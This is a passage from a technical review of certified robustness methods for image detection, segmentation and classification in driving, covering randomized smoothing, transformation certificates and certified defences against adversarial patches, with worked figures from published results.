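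A box has four such coordinates. The class label is treated as a fifth and is certified only if its upper and lower limits are the same. To check the position, the method tries all 16 combinations of the coordinates' upper and lower limits and finds the lowest IoU with the true box. The box counts as certifiably correct if this IoU is above 0.5.

Small objects are harder to certify under this test. Suppose a detector places the box around a sign perfectly, but the certificate allows each edge to move by up to 6 pixels. For a sign 125 pixels across, the size at about 10 metres in the earlier camera example, the worst-case IoU is 0.82. At 50 metres the sign is 25 pixels across and the worst-case IoU is 0.27. At 100 metres the sign is 12 pixels across, so opposite edges of the box could meet and the worst-case IoU is zero. A detector's boxes may well move less on small objects, but they would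 have to move much less for a distant sign to pass.

### Matching boxes across noisy copies

The percentile argument requires the same coordinate from every copy, but detectors return a list of boxes in no fixed order, and the list's length changes with the noise. If one copy lists a car first and the next lists a pedestrian first, the percentiles for the "left edge of box 1" mix positions of different objects and are meaningless.

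Chiang and colleagues divide the boxes in each list into bins by class and by location on a 3 by 3 grid, then sort each bin by the position of the box centres. A dog that the detector reports in only some copies then cannot change a car's place in the list of cars. Shorter lists get filler entries with infinite coordinates. The matching can still fail inside a bin, for instance when one of several pedestrians standing close together appears in only half of the copies and changes the place of every pedestrian after it in the list.

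They tested the method on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so the results aren't specific to driving. The score is average precision, as in the earlier YOLOv8 tests. The ordinary YOLOv3 detector scored 48.7%. Smoothing lowered this to about 32% on unaltered images, and the certified score for perturbations up to 0.36 was about 4.2%. Two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, scored slightly higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing but had certified scores below 2%. The certified score depended heavily on sorting and binning, and was only 1.2% for YOLOv3 without bins and with boxes sorted by the detector's confidence. It also depended heavily on a denoising network that cleaned each copy before detection. Without that network, even the best arrangement had a certified score of only 0.4%.

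A separate test on 500 photographs counted only boxes that the detector reported with high confidence:

| Limit on the ℓ2 perturbation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None added (no certificate) | 89.3% | 16.1% |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Certified recall is the share of real objects that the detector provably still finds under any allowed perturbation, so it limits the effect of hiding attacks. Certified precision divides the number of these provably correct boxes by the largest number of boxes that any allowed perturbation could produce, so it limits the effect of appearing attacks. Certified precision falls faster than certified recall because this maximum grows quickly with the size of the perturbation. Most of the missing recall is not due to attacks, because the smoothed detector found only 16% of the objects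 at this confidence level even without an attack.

A smoothed detector may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector and lowered its recall by only 1.1%, which they take as a sign that their bound is loose. But the attack took just 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies of the image, so the small drop could also be due to a weak attack.

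Research has extended median smoothing but not replaced it. *COMMIT* (2024) applies it to three-dimensional boxes from systems that combine several sensors. The main alternative is formal verification, which analyses the network's own computations instead of sampling its outputs. *LipSSD* (2026) describes it as not yet applicable to large detectors and datasets, and median smoothing as difficult to use where detection must be fast. Median smoothing is slow because it runs the detector 2,000 times per image.

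### Two million votes per street image

In semantic segmentation, each pixel's label can be decided by a separate vote. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, dealt with two problems with this approach. First, the radius for a whole image can be no larger than that of its least stable pixel, and pixels on the boundary between a kerb and a road are often unstable. Second, small error rates per pixel add up over the image.

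SegCertify fixes the radius in advance. It runs the network on 10 noisy copies of the image to guess each pixel's class, then on 100 more to test whether the true share of votes for that class is above a threshold τ, normally 0.75. Every pixel that passes gets the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.34 for σ = 0.5, and the method abstains on the rest.

Sture Holm's correction for multiple tests makes each individual test stricter, so that the 99.9% confidence applies to all the certified pixels of an image together. For a single pixel tested alone at that confidence, 89 votes out of 100 would be enough to show that the true share is above 0.75. For an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, the threshold starts at 98 votes. The pixels are tested from the most to the least convincing, and the test loosens slightly with each one that passes, so that 97 votes are enough once about four-fifths have passed.

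Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.34, the certified pixel accuracy was 86% and the mean IoU was 0.54, and SegCertify abstained on 10% of pixels. An ordinary segmentation model, without noise or a certificate, scored 96% and 0.76.

Mean IoU measures the overlap between predicted and true regions for each class and averages over the classes, so a rare class such as bicycles counts as much as the road surface. It fell by more than a quarter, while pixel accuracy fell by about a tenth. The losses were therefore probably larger for small or rare objects, which include many that a car must avoid hitting. The accuracy figure appears to count abstentions as errors. If so, about 4% of pixels had a certificate for the wrong label.

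These results depend heavily on image size. The network received each image at half its original width and height. At full size, with the same σ, certified accuracy was only 34% and mean IoU 0.06. The likely reason is that shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which roughly halves the noise to the σ = 0.25 used in training.

### Cleaning the copies with a diffusion model

Training on noise lowers accuracy on clean images. At full size, it reduced the pixel accuracy of HRNet, the segmentation network in these tests, from 97% to 91% and its mean IoU from 0.81 to 0.57. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues avoid this loss in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) by removing the noise before segmentation. The smoothing proof holds for any f, so f can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary segmentation network.

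The denoiser is a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. The method finds the step that matches the chosen σ and runs the model once from there to produce a clean image. Running all the steps instead lowered accuracy from 65% to 52% at σ = 0.5. It also changed the scene. In one indoor photograph, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared. A denoiser that produced a plausible street scene but removed a pedestrian would be a poor first stage for a car's perception system.

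The table compares the methods on the same 100 Cityscapes images, all at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.34.

| Method | Image size given to the segmentation network | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, HRNet trained on noise | half | 86% | 0.54 | 10% |
| SegCertify, HRNet trained on noise | full | 34% | 0.06 | 40% |
| Diffusion, HRNet trained on noise | full | 55% | 0.21 | 41% |
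| Diffusion, ordinary vision transformer | full | 65% | 0.28 | 36% |
| SegCertify, ordinary HRNet | quarter | 18% | 0.01 | 14% |
| Diffusion, ordinary HRNet | quarter | 68% | 0.29 | 32% |

Laousy and colleagues report that their diffusion method improves accuracy by an average of 21 points over earlier methods across two datasets. On Cityscapes, that comparison uses SegCertify at full size, where it does badly. At half size, SegCertify is well ahead of every diffusion result in the table. Diffusion helps most when the segmentation network was not trained on noise, and also at σ = 1.0, where it reached 47% accuracy against 6% for SegCertify at full size. The public denoiser accepted only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so every street scene lost most of its detail. A denoiser built for larger images might do much better.

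For the ordinary HRNet with diffusion, accuracy and abstention add up to 100%, which would mean that the method certified almost no wrong labels. Wrong labels may be concentrated on object boundaries, where the votes split and the method abstains. Still, HRNet mislabels 3% of pixels on clean images, so a near-zero share of wrongly certified pixels is surprisingly good.

### Later certificates for segmentation

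*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a method that tries a broader class for an unstable pixel before abstaining. If the votes for a pixel split between car and truck, for example, a certificate for "vehicle" would still be useful to a planner.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses the fact that a pixel's label depends mostly on its surroundings. It divides the image into a 4 by 6 grid and, for each cell, adds less noise nearby and more noise far away. On Cityscapes, even with 24 times as many noisy images as SegCertify, it did better only for models with a mean IoU below 0.21, which are too inaccurate to be useful. Massena and colleagues cite a running time of 1,204 seconds per image for the localized method. In tests by Laousy and colleagues, SegCertify took 93 seconds on the largest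 images, or 131 seconds with diffusion added.

Dropping random noise altogether gave the largest gain in speed. Massena and colleagues build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that a change of size δ in the image can change the output by at most L × δ. If L is 1 and a pixel's top class leads the next by 0.3, no perturbation smaller than 0.3/√2, or about 0.21, can change its label. One run of the network gives such a bound for every pixel, and the bounds hold with certainty rather than with 99.9% confidence.

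The method also accounts for the fact that an attacker must share one perturbation among all the pixels. If r₁, r₂, … are the pixels' individual radii, an attack of size ε can change a group of labels only if the sum of their squared radii is at most ε². With ε = 0.1, it could change the labels of at most four pixels whose radii are 0.05, even though each such pixel is vulnerable on its own. Researchers can run the same calculation on a chosen group, such as one pedestrian's pixels, to avoid an average dominated by road and sky. The calculation limits how many labels can change but cannot identify which ones.

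This is a large step towards certificates at driving speed, but it doesn't surpass SegCertify's accuracy. These networks reached 82% for perturbations up to 0.1, less than a third of the radius at which SegCertify reached 86%.

### A radius of 0.34 on a street image

Laousy and colleagues state that they certify at the original image size, following SegCertify, so the radius applies to all 1,024 by 2,048 pixels and not to the smaller image that the network receives. That makes about 6.3 million colour values, each between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by 0.1 has an ℓ2 size of

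0.1 × √6,291,456 ≈ 251,

which is more than 700 times the radius. Spread evenly, a radius of 0.34 allows each value to change by 0.34/√6,291,456, or about 0.035 of one grey level. If the limit applied to the 512 by 1,024 image instead, the two figures would be 125 and 0.07, which is no better in practice.

A standard digital image cannot represent a change that small. Brightening the whole frame by one grey level, the smallest possible step, has an ℓ2 size of 9.8, or 29 times the radius. Random sensor noise of one grey level has about the same size. So even a stationary car facing a motionless scene needs a new certificate for every frame.

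The smoothed network is likely to handle such noise anyway, because it averages over much stronger noise, with a typical length of about 1,250 at σ = 0.5. Random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction, but the certificate has to cover every direction, so its radius is much smaller than the typical length of the noise used to compute it.

The certificate covers local changes only slightly better. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1.7, which exceeds the certified radius. On a distant sign of 12 by 12 pixels, the radius allows a change of about 4 grey levels per colour value, far too little to cover a sticker or a projected pattern.

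The certificate does cover faint changes made to the digital image between the camera and the network. But someone with the access to make those changes could also replace the whole frame, so the guarantee is most useful alongside another check that would catch larger edits.

The radius for Gaussian noise is already the largest that can be proved from the votes alone, so a sharper proof would not extend the certificate to brighter streets or stickers. Covering those changes requires either more knowledge of the network or a different kind of randomness, such as random changes in brightness or viewing angle instead of random pixel noise.

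## Certificates for brightness, blur, rotation and camera motion

Brightening a street image by 0.1 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 251, far beyond any certified radius, but a single number describes the whole change. A certificate can limit that number instead of the distance between the images. The attacker may then choose any brightness shift, blur width or angle within a stated range, but may change nothing else. This threat model has only one or a few dimensions, however many pixels the camera has. Testing even a thousand angles leaves gaps between them, so a certificate needs a proof that covers the whole range.

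### Resolvable transformations

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended randomized smoothing to changes such as brightness shifts and blur. The method classifies many copies of an image, each with a random brightness shift or blur instead of random pixel noise, and returns the most common label.

The proof is simplest for transformations that the team calls resolvable. Write φ(x, α) for the image x after a transformation with parameter α. The transformation is resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter:

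φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ),

where γ depends on α and β but not on the image. (γ must also vary smoothly with β, and two values of β must never give the same γ.) In the simplest case γ = α + β, and the transformation is additive. Adding 0.1 to every colour value and then adding 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, is additive in the square of its radius, so blurs of 3 and 4 pixels combine into one of 5.

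The smoothed classifier applies its own random change on top of the attacker's change. If the two combine into one change of the same kind, the attack only shifts the random parameters. The proof can then use those parameters instead of the pixels.

### A brightness certificate in numbers

For brightness, each copy of the image gets a random shift, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Suppose the network classifies a share p of the copies as "stop sign", and an attacker then brightens the image by b. The shifts are now centred on b instead of 0. This is the earlier problem of the moving noise cloud, reduced to one dimension, so the attack can lower the "stop sign" share to no less than

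Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |b|/τ),

which stays above one half as long as |b| is less than τΦ⁻¹(p).

If τ = 0.4 and 990 of 1,000 copies get the answer "stop sign", the lower confidence bound on p is 0.976, as before, and Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98. The certificate then covers every shift up to 0.4 × 1.98, or 0.79. At a shift of 0.4, at least 84% of the copies would still get the right answer.

With pixel noise of 0.25, the same vote gave an ℓ2 radius of 0.49. A brightness shift of 0.79 on the 32 by 32 pixel crop has an ℓ2 size of 44, about 90 times that radius. The same shift on a street image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels would have an ℓ2 size of nearly 2,000, and the brightness certificate would be equally valid.

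Contrast complicates the formula. TSS models the two changes together as e^k(x + b), where k sets the contrast. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁+k₂) (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂).

Applying two brightness and contrast changes in sequence gives another change of the same form, so the transformation is resolvable. It isn't additive, because the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. The proof corrects the vote share for this rescaling and then limits contrast k and brightness b jointly, so the certificate covers a smaller change in one when an attacker makes a larger change in the other.

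On 500 ImageNet pictures, the classifier smoothed for brightness had a clean accuracy of 72.2% and a certified accuracy of 70.0% for shifts up to 0.4. Nearly all its correct answers were certified, whereas smoothing with pixel noise typically leaves a large share of correct answers uncertified.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) is a later framework for resolvable transformations and their combinations. It bounds how fast the vote share can change as the transformation's parameters change, and estimates this bound numerically where no formula exists. The paper reports 69% certified accuracy on ImageNet for the same brightness range, against 68% for TSS in its own tests. It also reports 66% for gamma correction, a non-linear brightness adjustment common in cameras. The largest gain over TSS was for shifts of up to 56 pixels along each axis, at 49% against 28%. But the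 TSS paper reported 50.0% for a wider range of shifts, so this gap probably comes from differences in settings.

These brightness certificates do not account for sensor saturation. A colour value of 0.8 brightened by 0.4 becomes 1.2 in the formula, but a real camera records 1.0. Darkening the recorded value by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of the original 0.8, so brightness with saturation is not additive. Li and colleagues certified the unsaturated version, so their certificate does not cover low sun that bleaches part of a sign. It also does not cover a shadow across half of the sign, because it requires every pixel to change by the same amount.

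### Interpolation errors in rotation

Rotation on a pixel grid is not resolvable, because no single angle exactly reproduces the result of two successive rotations. The rotated positions fall between the original pixels, so software computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest ones. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice averages it twice, which leaves it slightly different from the same picture rotated once by 30 degrees.

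TSS avoids this problem by returning to pixel noise. To certify all angles from −30 to 30 degrees, it rotates the image to many evenly spaced angles in that range and computes an ordinary ℓ2 radius for each rotated image. It then computes an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the image at the nearest sampled angle. If every sampled image gets the correct label and M is smaller than the smallest radius, the label is correct at every angle in the range. If σ = 0.5 and the lowest vote share at any sampled angle is 90%, the smallest radius is 0.64, so the sampled angles must be close enough together to keep M below that.

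The value of M has to be proved, because the distance could peak between two checked angles. TSS divides each gap between angles into finer steps and measures the distance at every step. Between the steps, it uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the squared distance can grow. The constant depends on how much neighbouring pixels differ and on how far each pixel is from the centre, since outer pixels travel further. The finer steps need little computation because they only require rotating the image, not running thousands of noisy copies through the network. For CIFAR-10, TSS used 556 main angles with 200 finer angles in each gap, and computing the limit took less than 2 seconds per image.

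On ImageNet, TSS certified that 30.4% of pictures would be classified correctly under every rotation within 30 degrees. This was the first non-trivial certificate of its kind on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network, and certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per picture.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy under adaptive attacks within the same ranges.

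| Change | Range | Certified accuracy of TSS | TSS under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | radius up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing over brightness and blur gives a large practical benefit as well as a proof. For rotation, the defended network did hardly better under attack than the undefended one, and for scaling it did clearly worse. The pixel noise required for the proof lowers clean accuracy so much that it cancels the gain. Scaling matters for driving because a sign grows by 30% in the image as a car moves from 50 metres away to about 38.

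### Three guarantees for a rotated image

Another problem is that a car never receives the unaltered image. For ℓ2 changes and unsaturated brightness shifts, a large enough certificate around the received image also covers the original. This fails for rotation, because rotating the received image back does not restore the original pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) addresses this problem in three ways, each with a different guarantee.

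Their heuristic defence ignores the interpolation error, takes a vote over randomly rotated copies and offers no certificate. On ImageNet pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees, with the worst of 100 random angles used for each picture, it raised accuracy from 56% to 76% without retraining. That is far above the accuracy of TSS under attack, but the test was easier, since the team appears to have chosen the angles to fool the undefended network rather than the smoothed one.

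A distributional guarantee holds for a stated share of images that resemble a test set. The defence uses sample images to estimate a limit E on the interpolation error. It then takes an outer vote over copies of the image rotated by random angles. Each copy's vote is decided by an inner vote over versions with added pixel noise, so that differences smaller than E cannot change the result. If E is large enough for 99% of images that resemble the test set, the rotation certificate is valid for those 99%.

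The version with this 99% figure certified 85% of handwritten digits, 25% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 6% of ImageNet pictures for rotations up to 30 degrees. It also certified 50% of pictures from a ten-class version of ImageNet. On both ImageNet datasets, the team estimated the error from ten random angles because bounding it over all angles took too long. The ImageNet certificates therefore hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random, which is a serious restriction for a security defence.

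Fischer and colleagues also count the rotation certificates of TSS as distributional. TSS starts from an unrotated test picture and proves that rotating it will not change the label. The certified accuracy is a fair estimate for similar future pictures, but TSS cannot certify the label of a picture that someone may already have rotated.

An individual guarantee certifies that the original of a received picture would have been given the same label. From the received picture and a range of possible rotation angles, the defence computes lower and upper limits for each pixel of the original. In a worked example with an angle between 23 and 26 degrees, one original pixel must have had a value between 0.73 and 1. The defence then bounds the interpolation error over all originals within these limits. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, it certified 81% of the attacked images, taking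 about 25 seconds per image. A car would need this kind of guarantee, but the experiments covered only digits because the pixel limits become too loose on larger pictures.

A software bug can make a certificate wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. Fischer and colleagues revised their published figures after the TSS team pointed out a bug, and the TSS paper thanks another researcher for finding one in its own first implementation.

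### Blur and other changes without a usable formula

Many camera faults, such as a lens out of focus or the blur from zooming or turning during an exposure, have no simple rule for combining two changes. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the change. Given an image and a severity, the surrogate encodes each separately, adds the two codes, and converts the sum into the altered image.

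Addition makes part of the change behave like a resolvable transformation. GSmooth covers the remainder with extra noise inside the surrogate. If the severity noise has standard deviation σ₁ and the extra noise σ₂, the certified severity in the two-class case is Φ⁻¹(p)/M, where

M = √(1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂²).

Here r is the surrogate's largest departure from an additive transformation. If r is zero, the formula becomes σ₁Φ⁻¹(p), the same as for brightness. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the certified severity is about 29% smaller than when r is zero.

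This certificate applies to the surrogate's version of the blur. To extend it to the real blur, Hao and colleagues prove that the certified severity shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − Aε, where ε is the surrogate's largest error and A depends on how sensitive its layers are. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate values of ε and r. Measuring ε on sample pictures does not prove that the surrogate is equally accurate on a new one, and a search for the largest r could miss it, making the certified severity too high.

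On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 25.0% of images for defocus blur, 39.7% for rotational blur and 44.6% for zoom blur. None of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify images against any of these blurs. For ordinary rotation up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6% of images, while TSS, which has an error bound tailored to rotation, certified 70.6%. GSmooth's certified results cover blur, pixelation and simple geometric or brightness changes on small images. They don't include falling snow, which the paper uses to illustrate its idea.

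*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, June 2026) describes image changes in words, using models that convert pictures and text into vectors in a shared space. Two text prompts define a direction in this space, and the method computes exactly where the label changes as the picture's vector moves in that direction. It needs no formula or training data for each change. But nothing proves that a real photograph of the changed scene would map to a point on that path, so the certificate covers the model's internal vectors and not what a camera might record.

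### Certified training and a steering network

All the smoothing certificates above hold with high probability and need many runs of the network. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents certificates that hold with certainty for a network that runs once per image. For a small range of angles, the verifier computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. It then carries these limits through the network layer by layer to get limits on the output. Over a wide range of angles, the limits would be too loose to prove anything, so the verifier splits the range into small pieces and certifies each one.

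The main advance was a verifier 60 to 42,600 times faster than DeepG, the best earlier method of this kind. The weights used to interpolate a rotated picture depend on the angle and the picture's size, but not on its content, so the verifier computes them once and reuses them for every picture. This made it fast enough to use during training, which penalises the network for its worst possible output over a small random range of angles. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had a clean accuracy of 80.5% and a certified accuracy of 63.2% for rotations up to 10 degrees. TSS certified 70.6% for the same range, but its guarantee is weaker because it is probabilistic.

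The team also tested a driving network that predicts a steering angle from a single camera image. The images, 66 by 200 pixels each, came from a public Udacity dataset. The threat model was rotation by up to 2 degrees in either direction.

| Training method | Average steering error | Certified average error | Width of certified steering range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rotated images | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
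| The same, with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| Certified geometric training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. The verifier could prove almost nothing about the two networks trained without certificates, since a range of 180 degrees allows any steering angle, though they may well have been fairly stable in practice. Certified training reduced the range to 5.43 degrees and gave a lower ordinary error than training without dropout.

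This result is useful because it bounds a driving output instead of a label. However, the test used recorded images, so no car responded to the steering commands. Yang and colleagues report that certification takes 0.11 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, which is the duration of about three camera frames. The car would not have to wait for certification, because the network itself runs at normal speed. But the proof starts from the unrotated image, so it has the same limitation as the rotation certificates of TSS.

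### Views from a moving camera

Rotating an image simulates a camera rolling about its viewing axis. When a camera changes position, the image changes in a more complicated way, because near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. A single image does not contain enough information to compute the new view.

Hanjiang Hu and colleagues developed two kinds of certificate for camera motion. Camera-motion smoothing, from 2022, takes a vote among predictions on views from randomly displaced cameras. Pixel-wise smoothing, from 2024, adds noise to the pixels instead and covers the gaps between sampled camera positions, much as TSS covers the gaps between angles. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that these methods need a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the scene. Researchers can scan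 a room in advance, but a car would need an accurate, current map of the street, including the pedestrians.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes an annual contest between verification programs that includes camera-motion problems built from MetaRoom, a dataset of indoor objects with dense point clouds. The networks sort 32-by-56-pixel images into 20 classes. For a small camera movement along one axis or rotation about another, the benchmark gives the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and the programs must prove that the label stays the same. The ranges are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. If the camera had a 60-degree field of view, that rotation would shift the centre of the image by about 0.0002 of a pixel. The designers chose these ranges for the contest, so they do not measure the most camera motion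 that anyone can certify.

Flat objects are easier, because a formula called a homography gives the new view exactly and needs no point cloud. If the camera turns by R and moves by t, each point on a flat surface moves in the image according to the matrix

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where K describes the camera's lens and image centre, n is the direction the surface faces and d is its distance. Movement enters only through t/d, so moving 1 metre has the same effect on a sign 50 metres away as moving 10 centimetres has on a sign 5 metres away. If the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula is valid for any scene, flat or not.

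Durand and colleagues at the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence track how each pixel's value changes with the camera's position or angle. They bound the resulting curve above and below with straight-line segments, and use a Lipschitz constant to prove that the curve never crosses them. A verifier called VENUS then checks whether any image within these bounds would get a different label. The method assumes that the lens is known and that nothing blocks the camera's view of the surface.

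Traffic signs are flat, so they should suit this method well. Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with networks from the verification contest. They allowed camera rotations of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to 1 metre, one axis at a time. The method certified none of the images for any of the six changes. It timed out on 178 checks, and verification took an average of about 89 minutes on a laptop. Failure to certify does not prove that a real camera movement would change the label, because the limits also include images that no camera could take. But the team attributes the result mainly to the networks, which other tests had already found to be fragile.

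Durand and colleagues also studied a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible during a landing approach. The method certified 16% of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and only 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Its developers had trained the classifier without a robustness objective, so certified training might improve these figures considerably.

### Certified ranges on a real car

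The table uses simple geometry to show roughly what these ranges mean for a car. It assumes 2.7 metres between the axles, 1.6 metres between the left and right wheels, and a speed of 50 km/h.

| Certificate | Range | Result | Equivalent on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture rotation, Li and colleagues | ±30° | 30.4% of ImageNet pictures | One side 80 cm lower than the other |
| Picture rotation, Yang and colleagues | ±2° | Average steering error at most 8.05° | One side 5.6 cm lower than the other |
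| Camera rotation, MetaRoom | 0.00025° | Range set by the contest | One axle 0.012 mm lower than the other |
| Camera movement, MetaRoom | 0.01 mm | Range set by the contest | 0.7 millionths of a second of driving |
| Camera rotation, runway classifier | 1° | 1% of images | One axle 4.7 cm lower than the other |
| Camera movement, runway classifier | 10 cm | 16% of images | 7 thousandths of a second of driving |

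Picture rotation is the only change here with certificates wide enough for ordinary driving. Its 2-degree range covers the lean of a car whose suspension is a few centimetres lower on one side. Hard braking and speed bumps mostly cause pitch, tipping the front of the car down or up. A height difference of 5 centimetres between the axles pitches the camera by about 1 degree, which is 4,000 times MetaRoom's range. This moves the scene by about 29 pixels for the camera described earlier, which is 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. That shift is more than twice the width of a sign 100 metres away.

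A detector that finds the sign again after each movement would remove most of this shift before the sign reaches a classifier. The certificate would then have to cover the detector too, which no method in this section does.

Faster vibration can also smear the image while the shutter is open. Hao and colleagues used their method, GSmooth, to certify three related kinds of blur. They also tested it on motion blur, the closest match to a shaking camera, but did not certify the results. GSmooth correctly classified 70.5% of small test images with motion blur.

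## Certificates against adversarial patches

Patch certificates cover stickers, which certificates for small pixel changes, brightness or rotation do not. They assume that the attacker controls only a limited area of the image, usually one square of a stated size at any position.

The first certified patch defence, from 2019, carried lower and upper limits for each pixel through the network layer by layer. Training took so much computation that the method worked only for small networks and small images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.8% for this defence on CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Most later defences either base each prediction on a small part of the image or mask parts of it.

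### How many votes a patch can change

The receptive field of a prediction is the part of the image that can influence it. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, VehicleSec 2023), a survey of 17 certified defences, reports a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a standard image network. The usual input is only 224 by 224 pixels, so even a small patch can affect everything the network computes.

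De-randomized smoothing, from 2020, classifies many copies of the image, each showing only a narrow band of pixels, and takes a majority vote. A patch can change a band's vote only if it overlaps that band. The method uses every band instead of a random sample, so its certificate holds with certainty.

Suppose that on the unaltered image the true class gets n₁ votes and its closest rival n₂, and that a patch can reach at most Δ votes. In the worst case, all Δ votes move from the true class to the rival. The true class still wins if n₁ − Δ > n₂ + Δ, which is the same as

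n₁ − n₂ > 2Δ.

A crop 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes if a band 19 pixels wide starts at every column and wraps around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. An attack could switch all 50 votes from the true class to another, so the true class needs a lead of more than 100. If "stop" gets 165 votes and "yield" gets 40, the lead is 125 and the certificate holds, because the worst attack would still leave "stop" ahead by 115 to 90. If "stop" gets only 135 votes and "yield" still gets 40, the same attack could put "yield" ahead by 90 to 85.

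The condition also sets a maximum patch size for certification. A patch 94 pixels wide can affect 112 of the 224 votes, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the answer. In the PatchCleanser tests, the certified accuracy of de-randomized smoothing was zero at a patch width of 96 pixels.

Narrow bands also lower clean accuracy, because each prediction uses so little of the image. A band across a speed-limit sign may contain no complete digit. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, de-randomized smoothing had a clean accuracy of 44.4% and a certified accuracy of 14.0%. Vision transformers suit the method much better, because they divide an image into blocks and can leave out the blank ones. A smoothed vision transformer reached 69.3% clean accuracy and 38.3% certified accuracy for the same patch size, according to figures collected in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its clean accuracy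 was still about 15 points below that of an ordinary transformer.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

If a blank square covers the whole patch, an ordinary network receives only genuine pixels and will usually give the right answer. The defender does not know where the patch is, so every possible patch has to fit entirely inside at least one mask. Along one axis, masks of width m spaced s pixels apart achieve this for patches up to p pixels wide if

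m ≥ p + s − 1.

For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, PatchCleanser's formula gives masks 64 pixels wide that start 33 pixels apart. The first covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers 33 to 96. A patch that sticks out of the first mask must start at pixel 33 or later, where the second mask begins. Six positions along each axis make 36 masks.

In the first round, the defence classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask in a different position. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each masked copy whose label differs from the majority and tries a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If all the resulting two-mask copies keep the differing label, the defence returns it. If no differing label passes this test, the defence returns the majority label.

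Suppose a sticker makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Of the 36 one-mask copies, 34 might get the label "speed limit", one "yield", and one "stop", because its mask covers the whole sticker. When the defence adds second masks to the "yield" copy, one of them covers the sticker and the label changes to "stop", so the defence discards "yield". The "stop" copy keeps its label under every second mask, so the defence returns "stop".

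To certify a labelled test image, the defence classifies the unaltered image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, that makes 36 × 35/2 + 36 = 666 masked copies. If the network labels all of them correctly, no patch of the stated size can make the defence return a wrong label.

The proof uses a mask M that covers the patch. Any copy that includes M looks the same with or without the attack, so its label is correct. The first round therefore cannot agree on a wrong label, because the copy with M alone gets the correct label. A wrong label cannot pass the second round either, because adding M restores the correct label and breaks the agreement. In the remaining case, the majority label is wrong. M's label then differs from the majority, so the defence tests M, and all of M's two-mask copies agree. The defence therefore returns the correct label without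 falling back on the majority.

The argument does not depend on how the network works, so the defence can use the most accurate classifier available. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Its certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, while the best earlier defence in the comparison had 26.0%.

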